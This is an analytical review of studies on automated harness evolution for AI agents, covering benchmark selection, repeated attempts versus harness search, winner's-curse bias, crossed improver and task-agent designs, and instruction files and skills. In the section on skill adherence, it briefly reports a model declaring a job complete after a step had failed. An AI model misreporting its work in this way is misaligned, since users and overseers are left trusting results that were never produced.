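Even if the ranking is fair, the size of the lift was measured on an unusual set of tasks. The 12 harnesses averaged 80% on all the candidate GDPval tasks but 50% on the selected ones. On BrowseComp the average fell from 44% to 27%, and on APEX-Agents from 39% to 22%. The selected tasks are harder than usual and respond more to the harness, so a company would probably gain less than 16.6 points on its own work.

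Xu's results, obtained without a sensitivity filter, suggest that the contrast between search and office work is not just a product of how *Evo-Bench* selects tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol developed its harness on five benchmarks and then used it on five others. The score rose from 34 to 90 on BrowseComp-Plus, a related test of web research, but only from 49.6 to 50.2 on APEX-Agents and from 68.5 to 68.6 on Claw-Eval.

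The jump on BrowseComp-Plus came from a simple change, which was to cut long command outputs short. The seed harness passed the full output of every command to the model, and a broad search could print tens of millions of characters. That exceeded the model's input limit and ended 65 of the runs. With the new harness, the agent answered 57 of those 65 questions correctly. A task's sensitivity thus depends on the faults in the harnesses being compared. The same questions would look insensitive if all the harnesses compared already limited their output, as most commercial ones presumably do.

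The selection may also make the improver's work easier. In *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026), one improvement method reached 63.0% when it learned from 80 coding tasks but only 57.7% with 200, and a well-chosen subset of the evidence could beat the full set. The improvers in *Evo-Bench* learn from 160 tasks that the designers already picked for being informative. An engineer starting from ordinary failed jobs would first have to work out which ones are worth studying.

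Two additional runs would measure these effects. Testing the finished harnesses on a random sample of the 2,329 candidates would show how much of the lift remains on unselected tasks. Giving an improver a random sample as its visible set, with the same held-out tasks, would show how much it benefits from seeing selected tasks. The filtered test set is still the more efficient way to rank improvers, because on unselected tasks most of the budget would go to runs whose outcome no harness can change.

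## Telling a better harness from extra attempts and luck

An improver that works for ten rounds usually gives the task agent ten attempts at every search task. Repeated attempts raise scores even when the harness stays the same. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An agent that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. A search for a better harness can use extra attempts to raise the final score without making the harness any better at new tasks. The new harness may itself make several attempts, as Magpie's did, or store what earlier attempts found out about a particular task. Picking the highest-scoring version also favours versions that scored well by luck, as it did with Magpie.

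*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a harness search with plain repeated attempts given the same budget. The search had no advantage on a standard set of command-line tasks.

### Four ways to use five attempts

Wang and colleagues compare four methods, each of which may attempt a task $K$ times. The same model attempts the tasks and makes any edits to the harness.

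In parallel sampling, the agent makes $K$ independent attempts with a fixed harness. If unit tests are available, the final answer is an attempt that passes them. Otherwise, the model reads its own attempts and selects the one it rates highest.

Sequential refinement also keeps the harness fixed, but the agent makes its attempts one after another. Before each new attempt, it receives a summary of the previous one and any test results. The final answer is the last attempt, or any attempt that passed the tests.

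In harness evolution, the kind of search that VeRO evaluates, all the tasks share one harness. The agent attempts every task once per round, and the improver edits the harness between rounds. The search returns the highest-scoring version, or the latest version if there are no tests. The agent then attempts the tasks with that version.

Harness scaling gives each task its own copy of the harness. After every attempt, the improver edits that copy using only what happened on that task. The final answer is either the last attempt or any attempt that passed. The improver can fill the copy with facts about that one task without penalty, since no other task will use it.

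### Results on Terminal-Bench

The main experiment used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of Terminal-Bench 2 with 28 tasks repaired. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with $K=5$ and a seed harness whose only tool runs shell commands. Wang and colleagues evolved the harness using the method from *Agentic Harness Engineering*, but switched off a component that looks up harnesses other people have already tuned for the benchmark.

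The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the three models and two runs. Pass@1 is the success rate of a method's final answer, and pass@5 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
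| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

With tests, parallel sampling scores 82.0% and harness evolution scores 69.7%. The comparison favors parallel sampling because it uses the tests to choose its answer from five attempts, which is why its pass@1 and pass@5 are the same. Harness evolution's score is the success rate of a single attempt with the new harness. The tests are also the benchmark's own graders, which someone with a new problem rarely has.

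The pass@5 column is fairer because both methods get credit for any success in five attempts. Harness evolution still trails by three points on average, but the whole gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, where it reached 64.6% and parallel sampling reached 74.1%. With Opus 4.6 the figures were 83.2% and 84.8%, and with GPT-5.4 they were 89.3% and 87.1%. For these two stronger models, editing the harness between attempts solved about as many tasks as trying again with the old one, so the extra work of editing brought no clear benefit.

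The rise from 67.6% to 69.7% is the relevant result for anyone who wants a harness for future use, but it is too small to mean much. With one attempt and the seed harness, GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in the experiment without tests and 56.9% in the experiment with tests. Chance alone can therefore move a model's two-run average by 2.5 points, which is more than the 2.1-point gain.

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the seed harness. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that revision can harm a strong model when it has only its own judgement to guide it. That explanation is plausible, but the drop is only five tasks out of 89, and two runs are too few to rule out bad luck.

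Doubling the budget to ten attempts changed little for Opus 4.6, the only model in this experiment. With tests, harness scaling solved 94.4% of tasks at least once and sequential refinement 93.1%, a difference of about one task. The budget doesn't count the resources used to edit the harness, which Wang and colleagues consider very small compared with those used for new attempts. Counting them would only have made the two editing methods look worse.

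### What 34 new tasks can exclude

Parallel sampling produces nothing that can be reused on the next task, so its success doesn't settle whether a search can find a reusable improvement. Wang and colleagues tested this separately by dividing the 89 tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for selecting a version and 34 for the final test. On the test tasks, the average was 63.2% with both the seed harness and the evolved one. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With ten rounds instead of five, Opus lost 0.3 points.

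An average gain of exactly zero sounds conclusive, but the experiment was small. Two runs on 34 tasks are 68 attempts, so the changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 mini each amount to about one attempt. The three models together made 204 attempts with each harness. If every attempt had a 63% chance of success, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.63\times0.37}{204}} = 0.048,$$

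or 4.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −9 to 9. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which narrows the interval somewhat. Even so, a true gain of five points would fit the result, and so would a loss of five. The experiment does make a gain of ten points or more unlikely for this kind of search.

The search may also have failed to return the best version it found. With one attempt at each of ten selection tasks, the measured success rate of a harness that succeeds 70% of the time has a standard error of 14 points, so choosing among five harnesses on that basis is close to random. The evolved score of 63.2% therefore reflects the performance of a typical version from these searches more than that of the best one. More selection tasks, or repeated attempts at the ten, would have made the score a better test of what the search had found.

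Wang and colleagues suggest that improving the harness may not help much on Terminal-Bench. A shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks that the models can solve, and the remaining failures may come from limits in the models. Their inspection of the edits supports this. The improver made sensible changes, such as adding reminders about the turn limit and checks for missing output files, but a core of hard tasks stayed unsolved. Many edits also recorded fixes for particular tasks.

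### Games, where changing the harness helped

The results were very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out by experiment what its actions do and how to win. If a person needs $a_h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a_m$, the agent's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_h}{a_m}\right)^2\right).$$

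An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count more toward a game's score.

Wang and colleagues started from VISTA, a human-built harness for these games, and switched off its note-keeping. With this fixed harness and sequential refinement, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 over the 25 public games. When it could keep and revise notes, it averaged 59.3. When it could also write its own skills, tools and hooks (rules that run automatically after certain events), it averaged 77.5. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups.

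Chance is unlikely to explain the rise with Opus. Its score went up in 19 games, down in four and stayed the same in two. Based on these differences, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is roughly 20 to 49 points. The gain probably isn't explained by removing VISTA's notes and so weakening it either, because Opus scored almost the same in plain Claude Code (44.3) as in VISTA without notes.

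In one game, writing a tool helped GPT-5.6 Terra progress much faster. The model had to match small symbols, which it took to be seven cells wide when they were five. With notes alone, it recorded one rejected combination after another and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. With the full harness, it wrote a tool that read the symbols cell by cell and compared them under rotation and reflection. It finished the second level in 32 actions and the whole game in 256.

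This is harness scaling, so each harness was adapted to one game. The symbol reader would be useless in a game about sliding blocks, and Wang and colleagues did not try a finished harness on a different game. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can build useful tools during an unfamiliar task, but it is not evidence that a search yields a harness that works better on new tasks, which is what most developers want.

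The methods were also matched only on game actions. Each could take up to 2,000, but reasoning and calls to self-written tools did not count toward the limit, and Opus called its own tools about 132 times per game. Limiting only actions makes sense where they are the scarce resource, which is the premise of the scoring rule, but a company paying for computation would need to compare total costs. The advantage may also be temporary, since VISTA's developers report perfect scores on the same 25 games with Claude Opus 5, which leaves no room for a better harness to raise the score.

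The second set of games came from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark by ByteDance's Seed group with 134 tasks that each run for at least 12 hours. In the five games that Wang and colleagues used, the agent writes a program that plays, for example, the dungeon game NetHack or runs a simulated transport company. The agent can submit its program to a hidden judge during the run and learn from the score. For harness scaling, the improver paused the agent after every three submissions or two hours and could then revise the harness. These pauses counted towards the 12 hours.

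Harness scaling raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These gains are uncertain because only seven of the ten pairs of game and model improved, while three got worse, and a fair coin would give at least seven heads in ten tosses 17% of the time. After two hours, GPT-5.4 averaged 32.8 with harness scaling and 41.0 without it, so a test that ended then would have favoured the fixed harness.

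Most revisions changed the agent's memory. The improver diagnosed failures, broke repetitive loops and pointed out details the agent had missed. Regular advice from a reviewer might have helped as much without any lasting change to the harness. A tester could check this by pausing the agent on the same schedule, giving it the same kind of review, and deleting the advice before the next pause.

Neither set of games was compared with parallel sampling, but that may not matter much for long tasks with frequent feedback. *EdgeBench* gave Opus 4.8 a 12-hour budget on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run averaged 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts reached 36.1. Sequential refinement was therefore probably the stronger baseline for the *EdgeBench* games.

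### The luckiest of five equal harnesses

Matching the budget doesn't remove the luck involved in choosing a harness. Suppose that a search produces five equally good harnesses, each with a 70% chance of solving any of 89 tasks. One run with one of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{89}} = 0.049,$$

or 4.9 points. The highest of five independent, normally distributed scores lies on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore score about 75.6% on average, and the search will seem to have gained 5.6 points when it has gained nothing. With 20 equally good harnesses, the false gain would be about nine points.

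The calculation assumes every attempt is independent and all the tasks are equally hard. In a real benchmark, the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, and these tasks add no noise. Suppose the agent always solves 50 of the 89 tasks, never solves 17, and has a 56% chance of solving each of the other 22. The average is still 70%, but the standard error falls to 2.6 points and the false gain to 3.0.

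Measurements suggest that real benchmarks lie between these two cases. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. The standard deviation between identical runs was more than 1.5 points, even with the setting that makes a model's output least random. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. With 89 equally noisy tasks, the standard deviation would be at least 3.6 points, and picking the best of five would produce a false gain of at least 4.1 points.

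Averaging more runs reduces the noise, but slowly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports an analysis of the same kind of data, which found that detecting a two-point gain on the 500 tasks takes about nine runs, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. On 89 equally noisy tasks, detecting a two-point gain would take about 50 runs.

The harnesses' scores can also share errors. If the 89 tasks happen to be easier than usual, all five harnesses will look better than they are. As *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) points out, positively correlated errors partly cancel in the differences between scores, which determine the winner. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the false gain from selection would fall from 5.6 to 4.0 points. But the shared error would remain, and running the same tasks again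 wouldn't reveal it.

Harnesses from a real search usually differ in quality, which also reduces the effect. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and $e$ the standard deviation of each candidate's own measurement error. When someone picks the best of $K$ candidates, its score exceeds its true quality by an average of

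$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

apart from any error that the candidates share. Here $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for five draws. If the harnesses are equally good, $s=0$ and the formula gives the 5.6 points from the example. If the true differences are as large as the noise, it gives 4.0 points.

Hu and Tang then measured the effect in searches that reuse the same tasks. Small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote a one-sentence instruction for jobs such as classifying questions or solving school mathematics problems. In each round a model wrote four versions, and the search kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Each final instruction was then tested on a separate set of 600 questions. When the search used 16 questions to select instructions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those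 questions than on the separate set. With 256 selection questions, the gap was one to five points.

Most rewrites after the first round made things worse, and between 4% and 39% were real improvements, depending on the model and the task. A lucky score can also block progress, because later candidates have to beat a score that overstates how well the current version performs. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their results are consistent with it but don't isolate it as a cause.

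Stricter rules for accepting a change did not lead to better final instructions than keeping the version with the highest score. It was more useful to score the first and last versions on questions not used in the selection. With 64 such questions, the average bias disappeared, but a single estimate was still off by about six points. These experiments changed only instructions. Searches over whole harnesses use far more expensive tasks, so they often have fewer tasks and probably more noise.

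### A search with a real test set

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, took most of these precautions and still found a large gain. Their agent plans multi-day trips, and a program checks the plans against fixed requirements. They set aside 72 of 120 tasks before any experiment and used them only to report results. They ran each candidate harness four times on the other 48 and measured every accepted harness again before the next round. This kept a lucky score from becoming the standard for later candidates.

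On the 72 unseen tasks, Qwen3.5-4B's average score rose from 0.16 to 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 0.32 to 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between single runs was about 0.023 on the search tasks, and results drifted by up to 0.05 from one night to another. Neither source of variation could produce gains this large. A different model, Kimi K3, wrote the edits, so this isn't self-improvement.

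Differences between the starting agents probably explain much of the contrast with Terminal-Bench. With the seed harness, Qwen3.5-4B delivered a plan in only 55% of its attempts, often failing because it repeated the same tool calls until it ran out of steps. With the new harness, it delivered one in 90%. A search has far more to fix in an agent with such an obvious fault than in one that already solves two thirds of its tasks. However, Tian and colleagues measured ordinary single attempts, so their result doesn't show how well the seed harness would have done with extra attempts that used as much computation as the search.

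### The held-out tasks in Self-Harness

In the Self-Harness experiments, a model runs on a search set of tasks, and the system groups its failures by cause. The same model then proposes several small edits to the harness, each aimed at one kind of failure. With MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9% on held-out tasks, whose transcripts the model never saw when proposing edits.

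The system also used those held-out tasks to choose which edits to keep, as Zhang and colleagues openly state. It accepts an edit only if the edit raises the score on the search tasks or the held-out tasks and lowers neither. The improver doesn't see transcripts from the held-out tasks, so it can't tailor edits to them, which guards against one kind of overfitting. But the held-out tasks serve as a selection set, so their scores are biased upward in the same way as the best of several runs.

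Across three models and three benchmarks, all nine final harnesses scored higher than the seed on both sets of tasks. The acceptance rule also makes this result weaker replication than it seems, because the rule had already rejected every edit that lowered either score. If an edit made no real difference, the system would discard it after an unlucky run and might keep it after a lucky one.

The MiniMax percentages come from only 21 held-out tasks with two attempts each. Successes rose from 17 to 26 out of 42, a gain of about 21 points. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 11 points, even without any selection. On the 43 search tasks, whose failures the edits were supposed to fix, the score rose by only seven points. The gain was three times as large on the held-out tasks, which the improver hadn't seen, and that is a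 reason to suspect that luck helped.

Some gains are too large to be explained by luck. GLM-5's score on AppWorld, where agents carry out errands across several apps, rose from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 held-out tasks, and the standard error of that difference is about five points. One of the new instructions was to read every page of a list before acting on it, which would plainly help with other errands too. By contrast, GLM-5's score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 48.5% to 50.0%, or one more success in 66 attempts.

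Zhang and colleagues used 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so they could easily add a proper test by running the finished harnesses once on the other 400. A review on Luna Shi's website proposes also comparing the harnesses with a general checklist written by a person. The seed harness was deliberately minimal, and several of the accepted edits are standard advice, such as creating the required file early and not repeating a command that has just failed. If the same short checklist helped all three models as much as the searched harnesses did, the search would have been a less efficient way to arrive at common practice.

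### When a search pays for itself

A harness search is a one-off cost, while parallel sampling adds a cost to every task. In Scale's Terminal-Bench experiment with VeRO, running the agent once on 89 tasks cost about $180, or $2 per attempt. Making five attempts instead of one would add about $8 per task. If a new harness did as well in one attempt as the old one did in five, a $500 search would pay for itself after 63 tasks. On Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues found no harness that came close to that when tests could be used to choose among the attempts.

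More generally, suppose that a new harness changes the success rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and the running cost per task from $c_0$ to $c_1$. If a solved task is worth $v$ and the search cost $C$, the search pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{C}{v(p_1-p_0)-(c_1-c_0)}$$

tasks. If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, it never does. A harness that raises the success rate by two points on tasks worth $5 each brings in $0.10 per task. If its longer prompts also add $0.12 to the running cost, every task loses money.

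Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, build a similar trade-off into the search itself. They run the unchanged harness several times beforehand to see how much its score varies. If a candidate's gain exceeds that variation, its extra running cost must satisfy

$$\Delta C \le \beta_0+\beta_1\,\Delta S,$$

where $\Delta C$ is the relative increase in tokens and $\Delta S$ the gain in score. The constant $\beta_0$ is the increase they tolerate for a negligible gain, and $\beta_1$ determines how much more a larger gain can justify. With Claude Opus 4.8, the resulting harness used 30% fewer tokens than one from a search without such limits. It gained 6.0 points on the Terminal-Bench tasks used in the search but 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a difference that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* would treat as possible noise.

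Confirming a small gain can cost more than finding it. At $180 per run, five runs each of the old and new harness would cost $1,800. A company with only a few hundred tasks might be better off spending the money on extra attempts.

In the simplest case, the new harness solves as many tasks as the old one but uses less computation. The improver's most expensive search in *Evo-Bench* cost a little over $500. If the new harness saves $0.10 per task, it recovers that cost after $500/0.10 = 5{,}000$ tasks. A company that runs 200 tasks a day would reach that point in 25 days, if it keeps the harness that long and saves as much on its own tasks.

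## Separating the writer of a change from its user

A search with a matched budget and fresh test tasks can show that a new harness is better than the old one. But when the same model writes the changes and works with them, the improvement depends on both abilities. The model may have written good instructions, or it may be good at using mediocre ones. A small improvement is just as ambiguous, since a model can write sound advice and then fail to follow it.

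### Two models, four pairings

Suppose a weak model solves 30% of a set of tasks with the seed harness and a strong model solves 70%. After each improves its own harness, the weak model solves 42% and the strong model 74%. A leaderboard that ranks models by improvement would put the weak model first, because it gained 12 points and the strong model gained 4.

Now let each model also write changes for the other. The table gives success rates in per cent.

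| | Weak model does the tasks | Strong model does the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed harness | 30 | 70 |
| Weak model writes the changes | 42 | 74 |
| Strong model writes the changes | 42 | 74 |

The weak task agent gains 12 points and the strong one gains 4, no matter which writer makes the changes. Both writers have an average lift of 8 points, so their changes are equally good. Perhaps both wrote an instruction to run the tests before finishing, which the strong agent already did on most tasks.

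The same two self-improvement scores could occur if the strong model were the better writer. Suppose its changes had raised the weak model to 50%, while the weak model's changes had raised the strong one only to 71%. The average lift from the strong model's changes would be $(20+4)/2 = 12$ points, and from the weak model's, $(12+1)/2 = 6.5$. Only the scores from the swapped pairings distinguish these cases.

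### The crossed design

Lin and colleagues ran this experiment with real models. For a task agent with model $f$ and an improver $e$, they define the lift of the pair as

$$\Delta(f,e) = J\big(f, H_T^{(f,e)}\big) - J(f, H_0),$$

where $H_T^{(f,e)}$ is the harness that $e$ produces for $f$ after $T$ steps. An improver's harness-updating ability is its mean lift over a fixed set $\mathcal{F}^{*}$ of task agents:

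$$\Delta_{\text{update}}(e) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}^{*}|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}^{*}}\Delta(f,e).$$

A task agent's harness-benefit is its largest lift over a fixed set $\mathcal{E}^{*}$ of improvers:

$$\Delta_{\text{benefit}}(f) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}^{*}}\Delta(f,e).$$

Both fixed sets contain Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. Seven models served as improver and six as task agent, which makes 30 different pairs on each benchmark.

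The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas and SkillsBench. MCP-Atlas has 500 requests that each need several calls to real online tools. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects specialised jobs from fields such as finance, engineering and natural science, and Lin's group used a version with 86 tasks. The improver could edit only skills on SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench. On MCP-Atlas it could also edit the system prompt and add to the memory. It could not edit the tools on any of the three benchmarks.

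In the crossed design, each pair of improver and task agent ran its own search, so the improver learned from the transcripts of the agent it was helping. A low lift can therefore also mean that the improver learned little from that agent's failures. VeRO's transfer study instead gave a finished harness to a new model.

### What the pairs achieved

The results for Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-235B on SWE-bench Verified closely resemble the invented example. Opus gained 2.2 points and Qwen gained 19.3 points when each used its own changes. But Opus scored 76.4% with its own changes and 76.6% with Qwen's, and Qwen scored 40.0% with its own changes and 38.0% with Opus's.

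The other improvers were about as close. Their mean lifts ranged from 5.9 to 8.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.6 to 3.6 on MCP-Atlas and from 0.7 to 3.8 on SkillsBench. The gap between best and worst was at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. Qwen3-235B came first on SWE-bench and last on MCP-Atlas. The best improver on SkillsBench was Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model in the study.

Lin and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation suggests that the improvers' ranking means very little. With one attempt at each of 500 tasks, an improver's average over three task agents has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The averages of seven equally good improvers would typically spread over about three points by luck. The same noise could hide a real difference of two or three points, so it is safer to call the improvers similar than equal.

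In one SkillsBench task, which involves processing a stream of job records, a small model wrote a skill that helped as much as a large model's. Without a new skill, Opus did not filter out one type of event and scored 0.67. It scored 1.0 with a skill written by either Qwen3.5-9B or Opus, because both skills prescribed the same five steps. Once a transcript reveals a missing step, writing the step down may not require a strong model. Shah and Kathrotia advise using an outside improver when the task agent is small, but this example suggests that a small model can sometimes do without one.

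The task agents differed far more. The table gives their scores with the seed harness in per cent and their harness-benefit in points.

| Task agent | Seed score: SWE-bench Verified | Seed score: MCP-Atlas | Seed score: SkillsBench | Benefit: SWE-bench Verified | Benefit: MCP-Atlas | Benefit: SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 61.0 | 25.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 54.0 | 24.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
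| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 42.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 25.0 | 4.7 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified, mid-strength models benefited most. The strongest models had less room to improve, but Qwen3-32B, which had the most, gained only 4.4 points. The pattern is weaker on MCP-Atlas and hard to see on SkillsBench, where a benefit of 5.8 points corresponds to five tasks.

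The benefit is the largest of three lifts, so luck also inflates it. Haiku scored 65.0%, 68.4% and 65.4% on SWE-bench with the three improvers' harnesses, compared with 66.0% at the start. Its benefit is 2.4 points, but its average lift is 0.3. Qwen3-235B's average lift is 17.9 points, so its gain is large by either measure.

Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should spend money on a better task agent before a better improver. They point out that on SWE-bench, Opus with its worst improver still scored 35.2 points higher than Qwen3-235B with its best. But Opus started 53.5 points ahead, so this comparison mostly measures how good the two models were with the original harness. The small differences between improvers are better evidence for the advice.

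### Skills that a model doesn't open or follow

A skill can help only if the task agent opens it and follows it. Lin and colleagues measured both steps on SkillsBench. Qwen3-32B opened at least one skill in 25% of its runs, while Opus, Sonnet and Qwen3-235B did so in about 96%. For runs in which the agent opened a skill, a judge model turned the skill into a checklist and compared the transcript with it. The judge was not told which model had produced the transcript. Opus followed the skill in 76% of these runs, Qwen3-235B in 35% and Qwen3-32B in 14%.

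Weak models also followed the instructions less closely as they worked. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence fell from 0.52 just after it opened a skill to 0.13 on the last turn. Opus's score fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. In one run, Qwen3-32B opened a skill for turning an essay into an audiobook. The skill listed other speech programs to try if the preferred one failed. The first step failed because of a missing file, but the model never tried the alternatives, and a few turns later it reported that the job was complete.

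Some failures to open a skill are faults in the harness. In another run, Qwen3-32B chose the right skill but put the request to load it in the same message as its analysis and plan. The harness accepted such requests only in a separate message, so it never loaded the skill. Shah and Kathrotia's rule would class this as a harness failure. A more tolerant loader might have fixed this, but the improvers weren't allowed to edit the loader.

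It isn't clear how much these failures explain the small gains. Qwen3-32B had by far the lowest rates of opening and following skills on SkillsBench, yet it gained as much there as Opus did. Its small gain was on SWE-bench, where nobody measured these rates. Qwen3-235B seldom followed skills on SkillsBench but gained the most on SWE-bench. A model that starts at 3.6% may also be unable to fix most bugs even when it follows good advice. Placing the skills directly in Qwen3-32B's prompt would show how much of the problem comes from not opening them.

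### Why *Evo-Bench* found a wider spread

In *Evo-Bench*, nine improvers raised scores by 6.2 to 16.6 points. That 10.4-point spread is more than three times the largest gap in the crossed study. A wider range of models is unlikely to explain the difference, since the crossed study's models ranged from one with nine billion parameters to Opus 4.6.

A more likely explanation is that the improvers could edit different things. An *Evo-Bench* improver can rewrite the tools and the control loop, which takes programming and debugging, whereas most improvers in the crossed study could only write advice. Writing sensible advice is easier than building a working web search tool, so a test limited to advice gives strong coders less chance to stand out.

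The seed harness matters for the same reason. On search tasks, where the *Evo-Bench* seed lacked a search tool, the nine harnesses' scores differed by up to 22.3 points. On office work, where no obvious tool was missing, they differed by at most 3.9 points. The spread was similar in the crossed study, where the MCP-Atlas agents already had 220 tools. These results suggest that improvers differ most when there is something difficult to build.

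The scoring method probably narrows the gap too. *Evo-Bench* scores the improver's final harness. Lin and colleagues score the agent while the harness is still changing. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and they record its scores before the improver sees the results. No task's score can benefit from its own transcript, but early batches run on a harness that has hardly changed. If one harness improves steadily from 0 to 20 points above the seed and another from 0 to 14, their final lifts differ by six points, but their averages over the stream differ by about three. Averaging over task agents narrows the gap further, since two of the three had little room to improve on SWE-bench.

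*Evo-Bench* may also exaggerate the spread, because of its selected tasks and its single search per improver.

Two more experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could give the *Evo-Bench* seed a good search tool, lock all the tools and repeat the searches. If the spread shrank to three or four points, building tools would account for most of the original spread. They could also run the final harnesses from the crossed study on new tasks. If the improvers then differed by much more than three points, the scoring method would have hidden real differences. Until someone runs these experiments, spending less on the improver is reasonable for a company that wants better written instructions, but risky for one that needs new tools.

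### Do instruction files help coding agents?

Many agents already write their own instructions, because popular coding tools have a command that generates a file such as AGENTS.md for a project. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added an instruction file. Four coding agents attempted each task once with no file, once with the developers' file and once with a file that the agent's own model had generated. The agents also attempted 300 SWE-bench tasks with and without generated files.

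On the 138 tasks, the average success rate was 59.6% without a file, 57.8% with a generated file and 62.0% with the developers' file. Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones ($p = 0.038$). On SWE-bench, generated files changed the average by half a percentage point. They raised costs by 20% there and by 23% on the 138 tasks.

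With an instruction file, the agents ran more tests, searched more of the code and used more of the project's own tools, so they weren't ignoring it. But the overview of the code, which most generated instruction files include, didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini spent extra steps looking for the instruction file and rereading it, although the harness had already put the text in its prompt.

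Files written by stronger models were no better overall than those the weaker models wrote for themselves. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the files for two weaker models, success rose by about 2% on SWE-bench and fell by about 3% on the new tasks. This agrees with the crossed study, but here the writers described a project without seeing any failed attempts, so they had to predict what a later agent would get wrong.

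Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also varied how the agent received the instructions. Claude Code and Codex worked without a file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with a set of pages they could open when needed. The success rates were 53%, 56% and 56% for Claude Code and 59%, 57% and 53% for Codex. These figures come from only 15 and 17 tasks. Khatri calculates that a test of this size would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time, so the study can't rule out a useful gain.

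Khatri read the near misses and found that the agents mostly failed at the programming itself, not because they lacked a fact about the project. For example, one task required the agent to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after the login had failed, a mistake that no list of project conventions would have prevented.

One file did include a useful warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.7 times with the optional pages. The average attempt got about ten minutes shorter, but the success rate hardly changed. The result covers only a handful of tasks, but it shows why success rates alone can miss the value of an instruction.

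### Human-written and self-generated skills

Skills have produced much larger gains than instruction files. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on the 87 tasks in the current version of SkillsBench. Each combination attempted every task three times with human-written skills and three times without them. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

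Unlike instruction files that repeat a project's documentation, the best skills supply a procedure that the model wouldn't have chosen. In one task, the agent has to identify flood risks from river data. Without the skill, agents improvised their statistics and succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. With the skill, which names the distribution that US government hydrologists use and explains how to fit it, they succeeded in 68.5%.

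The choice of tasks and skills also makes a large gain more likely. Reviewers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference, and the designers chose skills from the top quarter for quality. A company that installs an average skill for an average job should expect a gain of less than 16.6 points. Some of the human-written skills also add little. According to *SkillLearnBench* (2026), those for a travel-planning task mainly explain how to run ready-made scripts, which a capable agent can work out by reading the scripts.

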